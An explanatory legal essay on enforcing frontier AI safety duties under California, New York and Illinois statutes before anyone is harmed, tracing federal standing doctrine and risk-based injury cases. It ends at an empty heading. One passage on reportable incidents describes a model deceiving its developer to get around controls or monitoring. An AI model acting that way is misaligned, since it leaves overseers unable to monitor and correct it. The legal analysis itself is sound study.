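# Who can enforce AI safety duties when nobody has yet been injured

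## What does it mean to enforce a safety duty before anyone is hurt?

Enforcing a safety duty before anyone is hurt means taking legal action over a breach that has not yet caused an injury. Workplace regulators do this routinely. For example, an inspector can fine a company for leaving a pit uncovered in a workshop floor even if nobody has fallen in. This approach is new to AI. Since 2025, three American states have imposed safety duties on frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, and a company can break most of those duties without hurting anyone.

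California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, came into force in January 2026. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* calls it the first state statute specifically about frontier AI safety and transparency. New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act in March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Illinois followed in July 2026 with SB 315. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, highlight its requirement for a yearly independent audit, which neither California nor New York has.

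Duties like these accomplish little unless someone has the right to sue a developer over them and can do so competently. Because executives at the leading AI companies increasingly warn that their technology might one day threaten humanity, Law360's *Sue To Stop AI Armageddon?* examines whether anyone can sue before a disaster happens. The difficulty is that the people most worried about a catastrophe have not yet been harmed.

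### Harm-based claims and conduct-based duties

The usual way to hold someone to account for carelessness is a negligence claim. The plaintiff has to show that the defendant owed a duty of care, breached it, and thereby caused the plaintiff actual damage. Without damage the claim fails, however reckless the conduct. A company that leaves a pit open for a year is not liable in negligence if nobody falls in.

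Under workplace safety law, a company can breach its duty through its conduct alone, even if nobody is hurt. In *Lee Way Motor Freight Inc v. Secretary of Labor* (OpenJurist), a federal appeals court considered a rule that "covers and/or guardrails shall be provided" around open pits, tanks, vats and ditches. The rule applies whether or not anyone has fallen. The court held that it covered the company and that the evidence supported the finding of a violation.

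Such a system still takes account of possible harm. The federal workplace statute grades a violation as "serious" when there is a "substantial probability that death or serious physical harm could result", in the words of a court decision on Justia, so an official has to judge what a condition might do as well as what it has done. Even when a rule covers only conduct, there can be a dispute about whether anyone was near enough to the danger for it to count. In *Brennan v. Occupational Safety and Health Review Commission*, published on OpenJurist, inspectors had proposed a $35 penalty for building materials stacked too close to a floor's edge. An administrative judge threw the citation out, partly because nothing showed that the firm's own workers were directly exposed to falling material. The Secretary of Labor appealed and won, because it was enough that workers had access to the danger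 area.

Suppose an AI developer's published safety framework promises that, before each release, staff will test whether the new model can give expert-level help in making a biological weapon. With a competitor about to launch, the developer skips the test and releases the model, and nothing bad follows. Nobody has been injured, so nobody can sue for negligence. The developer has still broken California law, because a company that "fails to comply with its own frontier AI framework" faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, according to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). The size of the penalty depends on the severity of the violation, and the penalty can apply even if nobody was hurt.

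*Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026) lists the choice between preventing harm and responding to it as the first of seven factors in designing AI legislation. After an accident, a court knows what went wrong and how much damage it did, whereas a rule written in advance can forbid something harmless and miss the actual danger. This argument for responding weakens as the possible accident grows. All three state laws concern "catastrophic risk", which they define as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. At that scale, compensation comes too late for the dead, and the company might be unable to pay it. Senator Mary Edly-Allen, who sponsored the Illinois law, described its purpose as putting safeguards in place "before a preventable catastrophe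 occurs" (Illinois Senate Democrats, *Edly-Allen's landmark AI safety law to address catastrophic risks*).

To sue, a party needs standing, which is the right to have a court hear its claim. Federal courts grant standing only to those with a concrete, personal injury that has happened or is imminent, which is the main reason people who are merely at risk have trouble suing there. If the duty comes from a statute, a private party usually also needs a private right of action, meaning the statute's permission for private parties to sue over a breach. SB 53 gives a narrow one to employees whose job is to manage the risk of serious incidents. They can sue a developer that retaliates against them for reporting danger, and the court may award attorney's fees if they win. But an employee who has been demoted or dismissed has already been harmed. The New York and Illinois laws each disclaim any private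 right of action over their violations, so a resident alarmed by a skipped test cannot sue under them.

The remedies a court can order matter as much as who may ask for them. A civil penalty is money that a wrongdoer pays to the government as punishment. Damages compensate a victim, so a court cannot award them before someone is harmed. An injunction orders a party to do something or to stop doing it, and a party that disobeys risks punishment for contempt. In the case of the skipped weapons test, a penalty would cost the developer up to $1 million but leave the untested model on sale. An injunction could require the test, or take the model off the market until the developer has run it. SB 53 lets a wronged employee ask for an injunction against retaliation, but for breach of a safety framework, the penalty sections of all three laws provide only for money.

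### What the three state laws require

The three laws follow the same core template, as Davis Wright Tremaine notes in *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). They put the heaviest duties on "large frontier developers", which are companies that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and that, with their affiliates, took in more than $500 million in the previous calendar year. Such a developer must write, publish and follow a frontier AI framework, which explains how it identifies and manages catastrophic risks, including which capabilities it treats as dangerous and how it protects its unreleased models against theft. It must review the framework every year. With each new frontier model, it must publish a report that summarises its risk assessments and the involvement of outside evaluators. It must also regularly send a state office a summary of any assessment of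 the risks from using its models internally. It must report critical safety incidents within 15 days of discovery in California and within 72 hours in New York and Illinois, or within 24 hours if people face an imminent risk of death or serious injury. It must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about its compliance with its framework, but a reasonable statement made in good faith is not a violation. Illinois will add the outside audit from January 2028, when its framework duty also begins.

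None of this amounts to a general duty to build safe models. In the opening findings of *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), the California Legislature acknowledges that "collective safety will depend in part on frontier developers taking due care", yet no section that follows makes a lack of due care a violation. The state can largely hold a developer only to its own written commitments. That makes some cases easy to prove, because an enforcer needs to show only that the company did not do what it said it would, not that a model was dangerous. But it also lets the company decide much of what its duty requires. A framework with few firm promises is hard to break, and a developer can change an inconvenient promise if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. A developer that removes a promised test from its framework before skipping it might well avoid a breach, though removing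 it afterward would not obviously excuse one.

The statutes require developers to report four kinds of critical safety incident, three of which involve harm that has already happened: theft of or tampering with a model's weights (its learned numerical parameters) that results in death or bodily injury; harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about; and a loss of control that causes death or bodily injury. Only the fourth can arise before anyone is hurt. It occurs when a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, and in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. So if a thief copied a frontier model's weights, the developer would owe no incident report under these laws until someone died or was injured as a result. According to a California State Assembly analysis, amendments to California's bill narrowed some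 of the reportable incidents to those that actually result in harm, and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

New York and Illinois allow penalties of up to $3 million for a repeat violation. For a company with revenue above $500 million, even a full $1 million penalty is less than 0.2 per cent of annual revenue. Curl and Rozenshtein assess the feasibility of enforcement by weighing the certainty of penalties against their severity. With severity capped this low, deterrence depends heavily on certainty. If a developer thinks there is a one in ten chance that anyone will notice a skipped test, a $1 million penalty should deter it about as much as a certain penalty of $100,000. Delaying a launch could easily cost more. Bad publicity and lost customers may deter more strongly than the fine, but only if someone finds and proves the breach.

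### Who might enforce, and what makes an enforcer good

The most obvious candidates to enforce a safety duty are the people at risk, which in a catastrophe could mean nearly everyone. Advocacy groups may try to act on their behalf. In November 2026, for example, four nonprofits sued five AI companies to stop the development of more advanced systems (Public Citizen, *Coalition of Nonprofits Files Landmark Lawsuit*, 2026). A state attorney general, who is the state's chief legal officer and in most states is elected, can sue in the state's name. State agencies can collect reports, write rules or impose penalties where a statute lets them, and federal agencies might apply powers that Congress gave them for other purposes. Auditors cannot fine or sue anyone, but they can find a breach that someone else then acts on.

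A legislature can give any of these candidates legal power with one sentence of a statute, but the candidate it chooses may not be able to use that power well. An official with undisputed authority to sue may have no staff who can interpret the results of a weapons test, while a research group that finds the flaw in those results within a week may have no right to take it to court. Three tests help to distinguish a good enforcer from one that only has the legal power.

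Capacity means staff, money and investigative powers. Investigative powers matter because an outsider who wants to know whether a developer ran the promised test starts with the developer's own published summary, and the developer may black out passages to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. The developer must keep the full version for five years, but this helps only an enforcer that can compel the company to hand it over or that hears from an employee. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* provides for auditors who will have access to the unredacted documents and whatever else they reasonably need, though the developer may insist that they read the material on its premises and may restrict their notes and copies.

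Expertise means the ability to judge a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. It takes little expertise to establish that a developer skipped a promised test. It takes more if the developer ran the test for an afternoon, with clumsy prompts, and reported that the model was harmless. Deciding whether that kept the promise requires knowing how hard a competent tester would have pushed. In workplace law, the settled answer to the equivalent problem is to defer to a specialist body. In the *Lee Way* decision, the appeals court followed an earlier ruling under which courts presume that the Occupational Safety and Health Review Commission has technical expertise in job safety, and accept its findings unless they lack a substantial basis in fact. Frontier AI has no body with comparable experience, so a judge has less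 to rely on when two experts disagree about a model evaluation.

Independence means freedom from developers, electoral pressure and political superiors, and an enforcer can have one of these freedoms without the others. An elected attorney general takes no orders from an AI company but may think about its donations or how a suit will look in an election year. An agency head who never faces voters may answer to a governor who wants the industry to stay in the state. Congress dealt with part of this problem in workplace safety by separating enforcement from review. The Congressional Research Service's *The OSH Act* explains that Department of Labor officials issue citations and penalties, while a review commission independent of the department hears challenges to them.

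The Illinois rules for auditors address all three tests on a small scale. They guarantee access and require auditors to demonstrate competence, including experience employing or contracting with specialists in frontier model safety. Neither auditor nor developer may hold a financial interest in the other, and payment may not depend on the audit's result. But the developer chooses and pays the auditor every year, so an auditor who wants next year's contract has a reason to be lenient. Mandatory fees are one alternative to public funding for addressing this problem. New York and Illinois will each charge large frontier developers for the cost of administering their laws. Because the companies must pay however the officials behave, the fees probably add capacity with little loss of independence. Expertise is harder to acquire without losing independence, because many of the people best able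 to judge a frontier safety case work for a frontier developer, used to, or would like to.

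## Why can people who are only at risk seldom sue in federal court?

The Supreme Court derives the injury requirement from Article III of the Constitution, which lets federal courts hear only "cases" and "controversies". A risk of injury sometimes qualifies, but only when it is near and substantial, and even then it usually supports only an order to stop the conduct, not an award of money. Congress cannot waive the requirement. This last point matters most for AI safety duties, because the obvious solution when nobody can enforce a duty is a statute that lets anybody sue.

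### The three elements of standing

The modern test comes from the Supreme Court's *Lujan v. Defenders of Wildlife* (1992). The Endangered Species Act makes federal agencies consult a cabinet secretary before they fund anything that might jeopardise a listed species. In 1986 the government issued a rule that ended this duty for projects in foreign countries, and conservation groups sued to reverse it.

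Justice Antonin Scalia's majority opinion requires a plaintiff to show three things. The first is an injury in fact, meaning the invasion of a legally protected interest that is "concrete and particularized" and "actual or imminent". A particularised injury affects the plaintiff in a personal and individual way. The second is causation, meaning the injury results from the defendant's conduct and not from the independent choice of a third party outside the case. The third is redressability, meaning a favourable ruling would probably remedy the injury. The plaintiff must support all three with stronger evidence as the case goes on. General allegations may survive an early motion to dismiss, but later the plaintiff needs sworn statements of specific facts, and at trial needs proof.

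The groups relied on two members who had visited Egypt and Sri Lanka and hoped to go back to see crocodiles, elephants and leopards that American-funded projects threatened. The Supreme Court accepted that wanting to see an animal is an interest the law protects. But one of the members, Amy Skilbred, could not say when she would return to Sri Lanka, which was in a civil war, only that it would not be the next year. The Court held that such "some day" intentions did not make the harm imminent. Four justices also doubted that a ruling would help, since the American agency supplied less than 10 per cent of the money for the Sri Lankan project, which might well have gone ahead without it.

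The groups also relied on a provision of the Act that let "any person" sue to stop a violation. A lower court had concluded from it that everyone had a right to have the consultation take place. Scalia's majority rejected this, reasoning that the Constitution makes the President responsible for enforcing the law on behalf of the public at large, and that Congress could not transfer that job to the courts by declaring the public's interest to be each citizen's individual right.

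The opinion did allow some suits over procedural duties. People who live beside the site of a proposed dam, but not those at the other end of the country, can sue over a missing environmental impact statement. They can do so even without proof that the statement would stop the dam, and even if construction will take many years.

### How close the risk must be

In *Summers v. Earth Island Institute* (2009), environmental groups tried to rely on the size of their membership (main parts of the opinions reprinted in Gillman, Graber and Whittington, *Summers v. Earth Island Institute*). The Forest Service had exempted small projects from public notice and comment requirements, and used the exemption to approve a sale of burnt timber on 238 acres of the Sequoia National Forest. After settling their dispute over that sale, the groups were left with one member, Jim Bensman, who had visited many national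 forests and planned to visit more. Those forests cover more than 190 million acres, and Justice Scalia saw a chance, "but hardly a likelihood", that Bensman would come upon an affected parcel.

Justice Stephen Breyer, dissenting, pointed out that the Forest Service intended to run thousands more of these projects. With so many sales and so many members, he argued, the threat that some member would lose something was realistic, even if nobody could say when or where. The majority, in a 5–4 vote (Mank, *Summers v. Earth Island Institute*), would not accept a "statistical probability" of harm to unnamed members and required at least one identified person. This rule is awkward for a danger that falls on a whole population, because it can be nearly certain that someone will be hurt and still impossible to say who.

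In *Clapper v. Amnesty International USA* (2013), the Supreme Court ruled that a threatened injury must be "certainly impending" before someone can sue over it in federal court. Lawyers, journalists and human rights groups who regularly spoke with people abroad had challenged a law that expanded foreign surveillance, but they could not show that anyone had listened to them. For that to happen, officials would have to target one of their contacts, rely on this law and not another, win a special court's approval, and capture a conversation that included the plaintiffs. The Court found this chain of events too speculative. Some of the plaintiffs had paid to fly overseas and talk in person, but the Court held that people cannot create standing by spending money to avoid a speculative harm. *Standing and Probabilistic Injury*, an article in the Michigan Law Review, cites the case for the rule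 that someone who sues over a future injury must establish how likely it is.

Taken literally, "certainly impending" would rule out nearly every suit over a risk. In *Susan B. Anthony List v. Driehaus* (2014), a unanimous Court said that the injury must be either certainly impending or a "substantial risk", but did not specify what probability counts as substantial. The Susan B. Anthony List, an anti-abortion group, wanted to accuse candidates of having voted for taxpayer-funded abortion, and Ohio made some false statements about candidates a crime. A state panel had already found probable cause against the group over an earlier race, so the group had good reason to expect the same again. The threat was much more direct than in *Clapper* because it came from the authorities that the group was suing.

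Advocacy groups have also tried to count their own spending as the injury. In *FDA v. Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine* (2024), doctors and medical associations opposed to abortion challenged the Food and Drug Administration's decisions to ease access to mifepristone, a drug they did not prescribe. The associations pointed to the money and staff time they had put into studies, petitions and public education. Justice Brett Kavanaugh, again for a unanimous Court, replied that an organisation "cannot spend its way into standing", because otherwise any group could challenge any policy it disliked by spending a dollar to oppose it. A research institute that paid engineers to run the test an AI developer had skipped would probably lack standing for the same reason. Arguing that nobody else could sue would not help the institute, because the Court held that this is no reason to find standing.

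In January 2026 the Court relaxed the rule for one kind of plaintiff. Michael Bost, a Republican congressman, challenged an Illinois law under which officials count mail-in ballots that arrive up to 14 days after Election Day. Bloomberg Government's *GOP Lawmaker Prevails in Supreme Court Ballot Law Challenge* (2026) reported that he won 7–2. Lee, in *Court holds that all candidates can challenge rules governing vote counting in elections*, calls the opinion surprisingly sweeping because candidates can now challenge vote-counting rules without showing that the rules hurt their campaigns in any way. Chief Justice John Roberts objected to making courts wait for the count before they can judge the rules, and that part of his reasoning would suit a plaintiff worried about AI. But he based standing on an interest that candidates have and the general public does not, so the ruling does not help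 an ordinary resident.

Justice Amy Coney Barrett agreed with the result, but for a reason that might apply to more cases. Bost had to pay campaign staff and poll observers for two extra weeks, and according to Lee, Barrett treated money reasonably spent to avoid a "substantial risk" of harm as an ordinary financial injury. Taking her reasoning together with the mifepristone case, it seems that plaintiffs can sue over money spent to protect themselves but not over money spent to oppose what someone else is doing. They still have to prove that the risk is substantial.

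### Damages and injunctions after *TransUnion*

A plaintiff can prove that a company violated their personal legal right and still fail, because the violation must also have done some harm. Thomas Robins sued Spokeo, a people-search website, for publishing a false profile of him. The Fair Credit Reporting Act provides for statutory damages, which are preset sums that stand in for losses too hard to measure. In *Spokeo v. Robins* (2016), the Court held that a breach of the statute was not enough by itself, because the injury had to be concrete, meaning it "must actually exist". The Court suggested that a wrong postcode would hardly hurt anyone. Beske (2026) notes in *Article III's Constraints on the Legislative Power* that the justices accepted that a risk of harm could sometimes be concrete enough, and sent the case back for a lower court to consider the degree of risk.

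In 2021, *TransUnion v. Ramirez* sharply limited when people who are only at risk can sue in federal court. Sergio Ramirez had tried to buy a car in 2011. The dealer ran a credit check with TransUnion, a credit reporting agency, and the report matched his name to one on a Treasury Department list of people who pose a risk to national security. The dealer refused to sell him the car. When Ramirez asked TransUnion for his file, the company sent two letters. The first left out the alert, and the second disclosed it but omitted a legally required summary of his rights. Ramirez sued on behalf of 8,185 people who had received similar letters. TransUnion had sent misleading alerts about 1,853 of them to third parties, while the alerts about the other 6,332 had never left its files.

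The Court ruled five to four that the 1,853 class members whose reports had gone to third parties could recover for TransUnion's failure to use proper procedures, but the other 6,332 could not, although the company had been equally careless with all of them. Kavanaugh asked whether each harm had a "close relationship" to one that courts had traditionally recognised. Telling a car dealer that a customer might be a terrorist resembles defamation, but keeping the same falsehood in a file does not, because defamation requires that somebody else receive it. Class members other than Ramirez also lost their claims about the letters, because nothing showed that the faulty format had confused or misled them.

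The 6,332 also made the argument that matters for AI safety, that a false alert in a credit file is dangerous in itself because a lender might ask for the file at any time. Kavanaugh answered that if a woman drives home from work near a reckless driver and arrives unhurt, that is "cause for celebration, not a lawsuit". So in a suit for damages, a risk that has not come about is not a concrete harm. Jenner & Block's *Supreme Court Limits Article III Standing for Class Action Plaintiffs* lists two exceptions: the risk has turned into actual harm, or exposure to it has caused a separate concrete harm. The Court did not decide whether distress about a known danger could be that separate harm.

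Plaintiffs must establish standing separately for each remedy they want, and the Court treats injunctions differently from damages because an injunction is meant to prevent future harm. Someone who faces a risk may seek an injunction if the risk is "sufficiently imminent and substantial". In Kavanaugh's example, a woman who had to share the road with the same reckless driver every evening might get an injunction against him, but not damages for the trips that had ended safely.

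### What Congress loses

Beske objects that the Court has decided for Congress when the law may act. In 2003, to stop identity theft before it happened, Congress banned shops from printing more than the last five digits of a card number on a receipt and let customers claim up to $1,000 for a violation. The customer is about the only person likely to notice a violation, because receipts end up in pockets and dustbins, where the Federal Trade Commission will never see them. Since *TransUnion*, nearly every federal court to consider the question has refused to hear these customers' claims, because a bad receipt creates only a chance of theft. The possibility of an injunction helps little, because a customer would have to show a substantial risk from the next receipt, and without the $1,000 few people have any reason to check.

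Kavanaugh's driver is also a convenient example, as Beske points out, because by the end of the evening everyone knows that no harm was done. By contrast, a steelworker who breathes too much benzene, an industrial chemical linked to leukaemia, may wait decades to find out whether it did harm, and under *TransUnion* Congress cannot give that worker damages in the meantime. An AI model released without its weapons test looks more like the benzene case, since nobody can say on any particular day that the danger has passed.

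The Court's reasoning rests on the separation of powers. In a passage that JD Supra quotes, the Court said that without a concrete harm requirement, Congress could let "virtually any citizen" sue "virtually any defendant" over almost any federal law. The Constitution leaves decisions about which breaches to pursue, and how hard, to an executive accountable to voters. A private plaintiff seeking $1,000 doesn't have that accountability and has no reason to overlook a trivial breach.

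Beske replies that this reasoning comes from suits like *Lujan*, in which private groups tried to make the government enforce the law, whereas Ramirez was suing a company about his own credit file. That seems right for credit files and receipts, where the company owes its duty to a particular person, but it is much less persuasive for a safety test that a developer owes to the public as a whole. Even Justice Clarence Thomas, who dissented in *TransUnion* and would have let the entire class sue, distinguishes private rights from duties owed to the community, and would require individual harm before a private person could enforce the latter. Justice Elena Kagan's dissent is more favorable to people who are only at risk, since it would defer to Congress about which risks count. But Kagan also insisted on a concrete injury and, as *Court limits standing in credit-reporting lawsuit* (Howe, 2021)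 reported, expected to reach the same result as Thomas "in all but highly unusual cases". A Court that adopted Beske's view of *TransUnion* might therefore allow suits under the receipts law and still turn away a resident who sued over a skipped AI test.

Beske's conclusion that Congress must wait for the harm is also too broad if it is meant to cover every kind of enforcement. Congress can still create an agency, set fines, or make a breach a crime. But it can no longer use damages in federal court to pay private people to look for breaches that have not yet hurt them. How much that matters depends on whether a public enforcer would find the same breaches, which it plainly would not have done with receipts.

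### A federal statute on skipped safety tests

Suppose Congress copied California's duty to follow a published safety framework into federal law and let any resident sue over a skipped safety test for $1,000 and an injunction. A developer then releases a model without running a test it had promised, which would have checked whether the model could help someone make biological weapons. A teacher in Ohio sues the following week, and the developer admits it skipped the test.

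The claim for $1,000 would almost certainly fail. Nobody has used the model to hurt the teacher, and a skipped test resembles no injury that courts have traditionally recognised. The teacher might testify to losing sleep over the risk, but the Court left open in *TransUnion* whether such distress is enough for standing. After *Clapper*, a judge may well say that if a harm is too speculative to give standing, fear of it is not enough either.

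The claim for an injunction is stronger, but the teacher would need to show an imminent and substantial risk. For an attack to reach the teacher, the model would have to be able to give expert-level help, someone would have to want that help and get past the model's safeguards, the weapon would have to work, and the attacker would have to use it within reach of the teacher's town in Ohio. This chain of events is at least as long as the one that failed to establish standing in *Clapper*. The breach itself makes standing harder to prove, because the best evidence of the model's capability would be the result of the test the developer never ran.

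People who are only at risk would also struggle to show causation and redressability. The attacker would be the sort of independent third party that worried the Supreme Court in *Lujan*. An order to run the test would not by itself make anyone safer, because the developer could get a bad result and keep selling the model unless the framework forbade that. The attacker could also use a rival's model if it were just as capable. A safety test is much like an environmental impact statement, so the exception for the dam's neighbour would ease these difficulties for anyone who qualified. But the exception covers only people whose own concrete interests are under threat, and a teacher in Ohio is no closer to a model on the internet than anyone else is.

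Congress could try to help by including findings in the statute about how untested models lead to attacks. In a separate opinion in *Lujan*, Justice Anthony Kennedy wrote that Congress may "articulate chains of causation" that create a case where none existed before. After *TransUnion*, though, a judge would treat such findings as useful evidence but still ask whether the teacher had suffered a real harm.

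A right to information might work better than a right to sue over the test. In *FEC v. Akins* (1998), Beske recalls, the Court let voters sue for campaign finance records that a statute entitled them to see, even though every other voter lacked the same records. Congress could likewise entitle residents to a developer's test results. The teacher could then complain of being denied a document, not just of being in danger. But in *TransUnion* the Court also asked what "downstream consequences" followed from the missing information, so the teacher would need a use for the results, such as deciding whether to let pupils work with the model. Even if the teacher won, the court might order the developer only to hand over the document.

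The people with the best claim to standing under such a statute are probably those with money at stake. If a hospital paid extra for a model because the developer had promised to test it, the hospital could argue that it did not get what it paid for. A competing developer might have spent two months on its own tests and lost customers to the company that skipped them. It could cite *Lujan*, in which the Supreme Court listed protection from competition among the interests that Congress can let a company defend in court. Neither would be suing mainly to prevent a catastrophe. The hospital might settle for a refund, and the competitor might hesitate to invite the same scrutiny of its own tests.

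## How large must a risk be before a court treats it as an injury?

No court has set a minimum, and the Supreme Court has never said how likely a "substantial risk" must be. Lower federal courts have accepted a risk as small as 1 in 200,000 as an injury, but have also turned away a group that claimed a larger one. A plaintiff suing over a catastrophic AI risk could probably allege a probability that high, but would find it harder to prove where the figure came from or that an order against one developer would change it.

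### Skin cancer and tyre pressure

The most generous ruling, the D.C. Circuit's *Natural Resources Defense Council v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2006), concerned methyl bromide, a pesticide that damages the ozone layer, which shields people from ultraviolet radiation. An international treaty banned developed countries from producing it after 2004, except for uses that the treaty's members agreed were critical. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) then allowed 16.8 million pounds of new production and consumption for such uses. The Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an environmental group, sued because it thought this was too much. Its expert expected the exemption to cause more than 10 deaths, 2,000 nonfatal skin cancers and 700 cataracts.

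The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington that hears many challenges to federal rules, first dismissed the case because the yearly risk to each NRDC member was trivial. EPA's own expert then explained that yearly figures were impractical for this kind of harm and that lifetime risk was a better measure. EPA put each person's added lifetime chance of nonfatal skin cancer at 1 in 129,000, and an industry group put it at 1 in 200,000. Considering the same risk over a lifetime, the court held that either figure was enough, since it could infer that two to four of the NRDC's nearly half a million members would get cancer because of the rule. The court declined to say whether standing should depend on numbers at all, and the NRDC later lost the case on other grounds.

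A year later, the same court applied a stricter test. Congress had ordered that new cars warn drivers about under-inflated tyres. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration wrote a rule that gave the warning light up to 20 minutes to come on and did not require the system to work with replacement tyres. Public Citizen, a consumer group, argued that the statute required more and that a stricter rule would save several hundred people a year from injury. The D.C. Circuit (2007) replied that nobody could say which of 300 million Americans those people would be, or when they would crash. It would hear such a case only if the agency's decision had made the harm substantially more likely, and if the total risk, including that increase, was itself substantial. Public Citizen could not meet this test by adding up the small risks to its 130,000 members, because each member's claim would still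 be speculative.

The court also refused to treat the risk itself as the injury. It reasoned that a risk is abstract and affects everyone equally, whereas a crash hurts particular people. It added that if being at risk were an injury, the requirement that harm be imminent would not exclude anyone.

Public Citizen returned to court with a statistician, who estimated that one part of the rule added between 0.21 and 1.2 in a million to each member's yearly risk of death, or between 1.2 and 8.3 in 100,000 over a lifetime. The risk was larger than in the pesticide case, and the harm was worse. But the D.C. Circuit ruled against the group in *Public Citizen, Inc. v. National Highway Traffic Safety Administration* (2008) because it found the figures unreliable. The statistician had included failures of recalled tyres, which usually had structural defects. He had also counted the 58 per cent of cars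 in which Public Citizen's preferred standard would warn drivers sooner, but not the 39 per cent in which it would warn them later.

The judges in the tyre case applied their court's earlier rulings reluctantly. They wrote that, based on the Supreme Court's precedents alone, they would have agreed with their colleague Judge Sentelle, who wanted to abandon "this idea of probabilistic harm". One of them was Brett Kavanaugh, who later wrote the Supreme Court's opinion in *TransUnion*. So a plaintiff who relies on the pesticide case today can't be confident that the Supreme Court would uphold it.

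### Does a worse harm need a smaller probability?

The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York, has been more willing to let severity make up for a low probability. Michael Baur, who regularly ate meat, sued to make the Department of Agriculture ban meat from "downed" livestock, animals too ill to stand. He argued that these animals were especially likely to have mad cow disease, which can give people a fatal brain disease. Inspectors had never found mad cow disease in the United States, but in *Baur v. Veneman* (2003), two of the three judges let his lawsuit continue. They treated exposure to dangerous food as the injury, so the exposure had to be imminent but the illness did not. Baur had to show a "credible threat of harm", and the necessary probability would fall as the harm got worse. For an incurable and deadly disease, "even a moderate increase" in risk might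 be enough.

This sliding scale would help a plaintiff worried about human extinction, since no harm is more severe. But the Second Circuit limited its holding to food and drug safety suits by people who say they are exposed to a dangerous product. Someone who has never used an AI model but fears what a stranger might do with one is not exposed to the product in the way that someone who eats beef is.

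Nash (2013), in *Standing's expected value*, would go much further and find an injury in fact whenever the expected value of a plaintiff's loss, which is its size multiplied by its probability, is above zero. A 1 in 10,000 chance of losing $100,000 is equivalent to losing $10, and nobody doubts that a $10 loss is an injury. Using the government's figures for the value of a life, Nash puts a 1 in 100,000 risk of death at $60. A judge would not need to determine the exact amount.

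Curtis Bradley and Ernest Young object in *Standing and Probabilistic Injury* that courts generally award damages only for harm that has happened, so an investor's way of valuing risk may not suit legal remedies. That is a good reason not to compensate people for risks that never come about, but it has less force against an injunction. A bigger problem with Nash's test is that it excludes so little. Almost anything a frontier developer does might make a disaster slightly more or less likely. A new model could help a terrorist and also speed up vaccine development, and the tyre case shows what can happen to a plaintiff who counts only the risks or only the benefits. *Standing Uncertainty*, a student note in the Michigan Law Review, proposes more modestly that judges use expected value to help decide which risks are substantial. Courts could then keep a threshold and lower it for worse harms.

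### The attempt to stop the Large Hadron Collider

The closest precedent for a suit about extinction is an attempt to stop the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva. In March 2008, Luis Sancho and Walter Wagner asked a federal court in Hawaii to block it because its collisions might destroy the Earth. They said the collisions could start a runaway reaction that turned the planet into a single "strangelet", a lump of exotic matter; create a microscopic black hole that the Earth would fall into; or produce a magnetic monopole, a hypothetical particle with only one magnetic pole, that set off another runaway reaction. They argued that federal law required an environmental impact statement first, because American agencies had helped to build the collider.

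In *Sancho v. U.S. Department of Energy* (2008), Judge Helen Gillmor of the U.S. District Court for the District of Hawaii dismissed a challenge to the Large Hadron Collider without deciding whether the plaintiffs had standing. The law requires an environmental impact statement only for "major Federal actions", and she held that the collider did not qualify because the United States did not control it and had paid $531 million, less than 10 per cent of the construction cost. Gillmor accepted that the debate about the collider's possible effects was "of concern to more than just the physicists", but thought it belonged in the political process.

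Wagner appealed and lost on standing. The Ninth Circuit found that he had alleged at most "potential adverse consequences", and that a speculative fear of future harm is not an injury (the ruling is reprinted in full in Symmetry's *LHC lawsuit dismissed by US court*, 2010). The judges added that a ruling against the American government would have no effect on the collider, because it belonged to CERN, a European organisation that Wagner had never properly served with the lawsuit. A group of physicists, including two Nobel laureates, had similarly argued in a brief described by the Atlantic Legal Foundation (2009) that the project would continue even if the United States withdrew its share of the money.

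A developer sued in California, which the Ninth Circuit also covers, would certainly cite this ruling. But the plaintiff could sue the company that built the model rather than a minor funder. In the collider case, the government also had a safety review that found "no basis for any concerns", whereas some AI executives themselves warn of catastrophe. And the Ninth Circuit never asked how small the chance of destroying the Earth would have to be before a court could ignore it, which would have been the obvious question under the Second Circuit's sliding scale.

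### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose there is a 1.00 per cent chance each year of a disaster that kills a tenth of the population, and a developer's breach of a safety duty raises it to 1.01 per cent. The breach adds 0.01 percentage points, or 1 in 10,000, to the chance of the disaster. Since each person has a 1 in 10 chance of dying if it happens, the breach adds 1 in 100,000 to everyone's risk of death that year. For an advocacy group with 500,000 members, that is five more expected deaths.

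This added risk would easily satisfy the standard in the pesticide case. It is higher than 1 in 129,000, the harm is death instead of a nonfatal cancer, and the members face the risk again every year that the breach continues. The added risk is also at least eight times the yearly risk that Public Citizen claimed in the tyre case.

The result under the two-part test from the tyre case is harder to predict. The second part concerns the total risk after the breach. Each member now has about a 1 in 990 chance of dying in the disaster each year, or roughly 1 in 100 over a decade, and a court that accepted those figures would probably call them substantial. The first part concerns the increase in risk. An extra 1 in 100,000 was more than enough in the pesticide case, but here the breach has made each person's risk only 1 per cent higher than before. The developer would argue that 99 per cent of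 the danger has nothing to do with the breach. The D.C. Circuit gave no numerical rule and did not say whether an increase has to be large compared with the existing risk.

Cancer and catastrophe also differ in how likely they are to harm any member at all, which the average of five deaths hides. Skin cancers mostly strike people independently, so if the NRDC could expect two to four cases, the chance of at least one was about 90 per cent or more. The breach, in any one year, has a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing about 50,000 of the group's members, and otherwise kills none of them. The group therefore could not honestly tell a judge that about five members will die, which is the kind of inference the D.C. Circuit relied on when it let the NRDC sue. It could still easily name a member at risk, as the Supreme Court has required since *Summers*, because the disaster threatens everyone.

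At Nash's price of $60 per person, the added risk would cost the group's members $30 million a year and all of the roughly 340 million Americans about $20 billion a year. Even if no court accepted the larger figure as proof of an injury, it suggests that California's maximum fine of $1 million could be far less than the harm a breach risks.

### What the arithmetic leaves out

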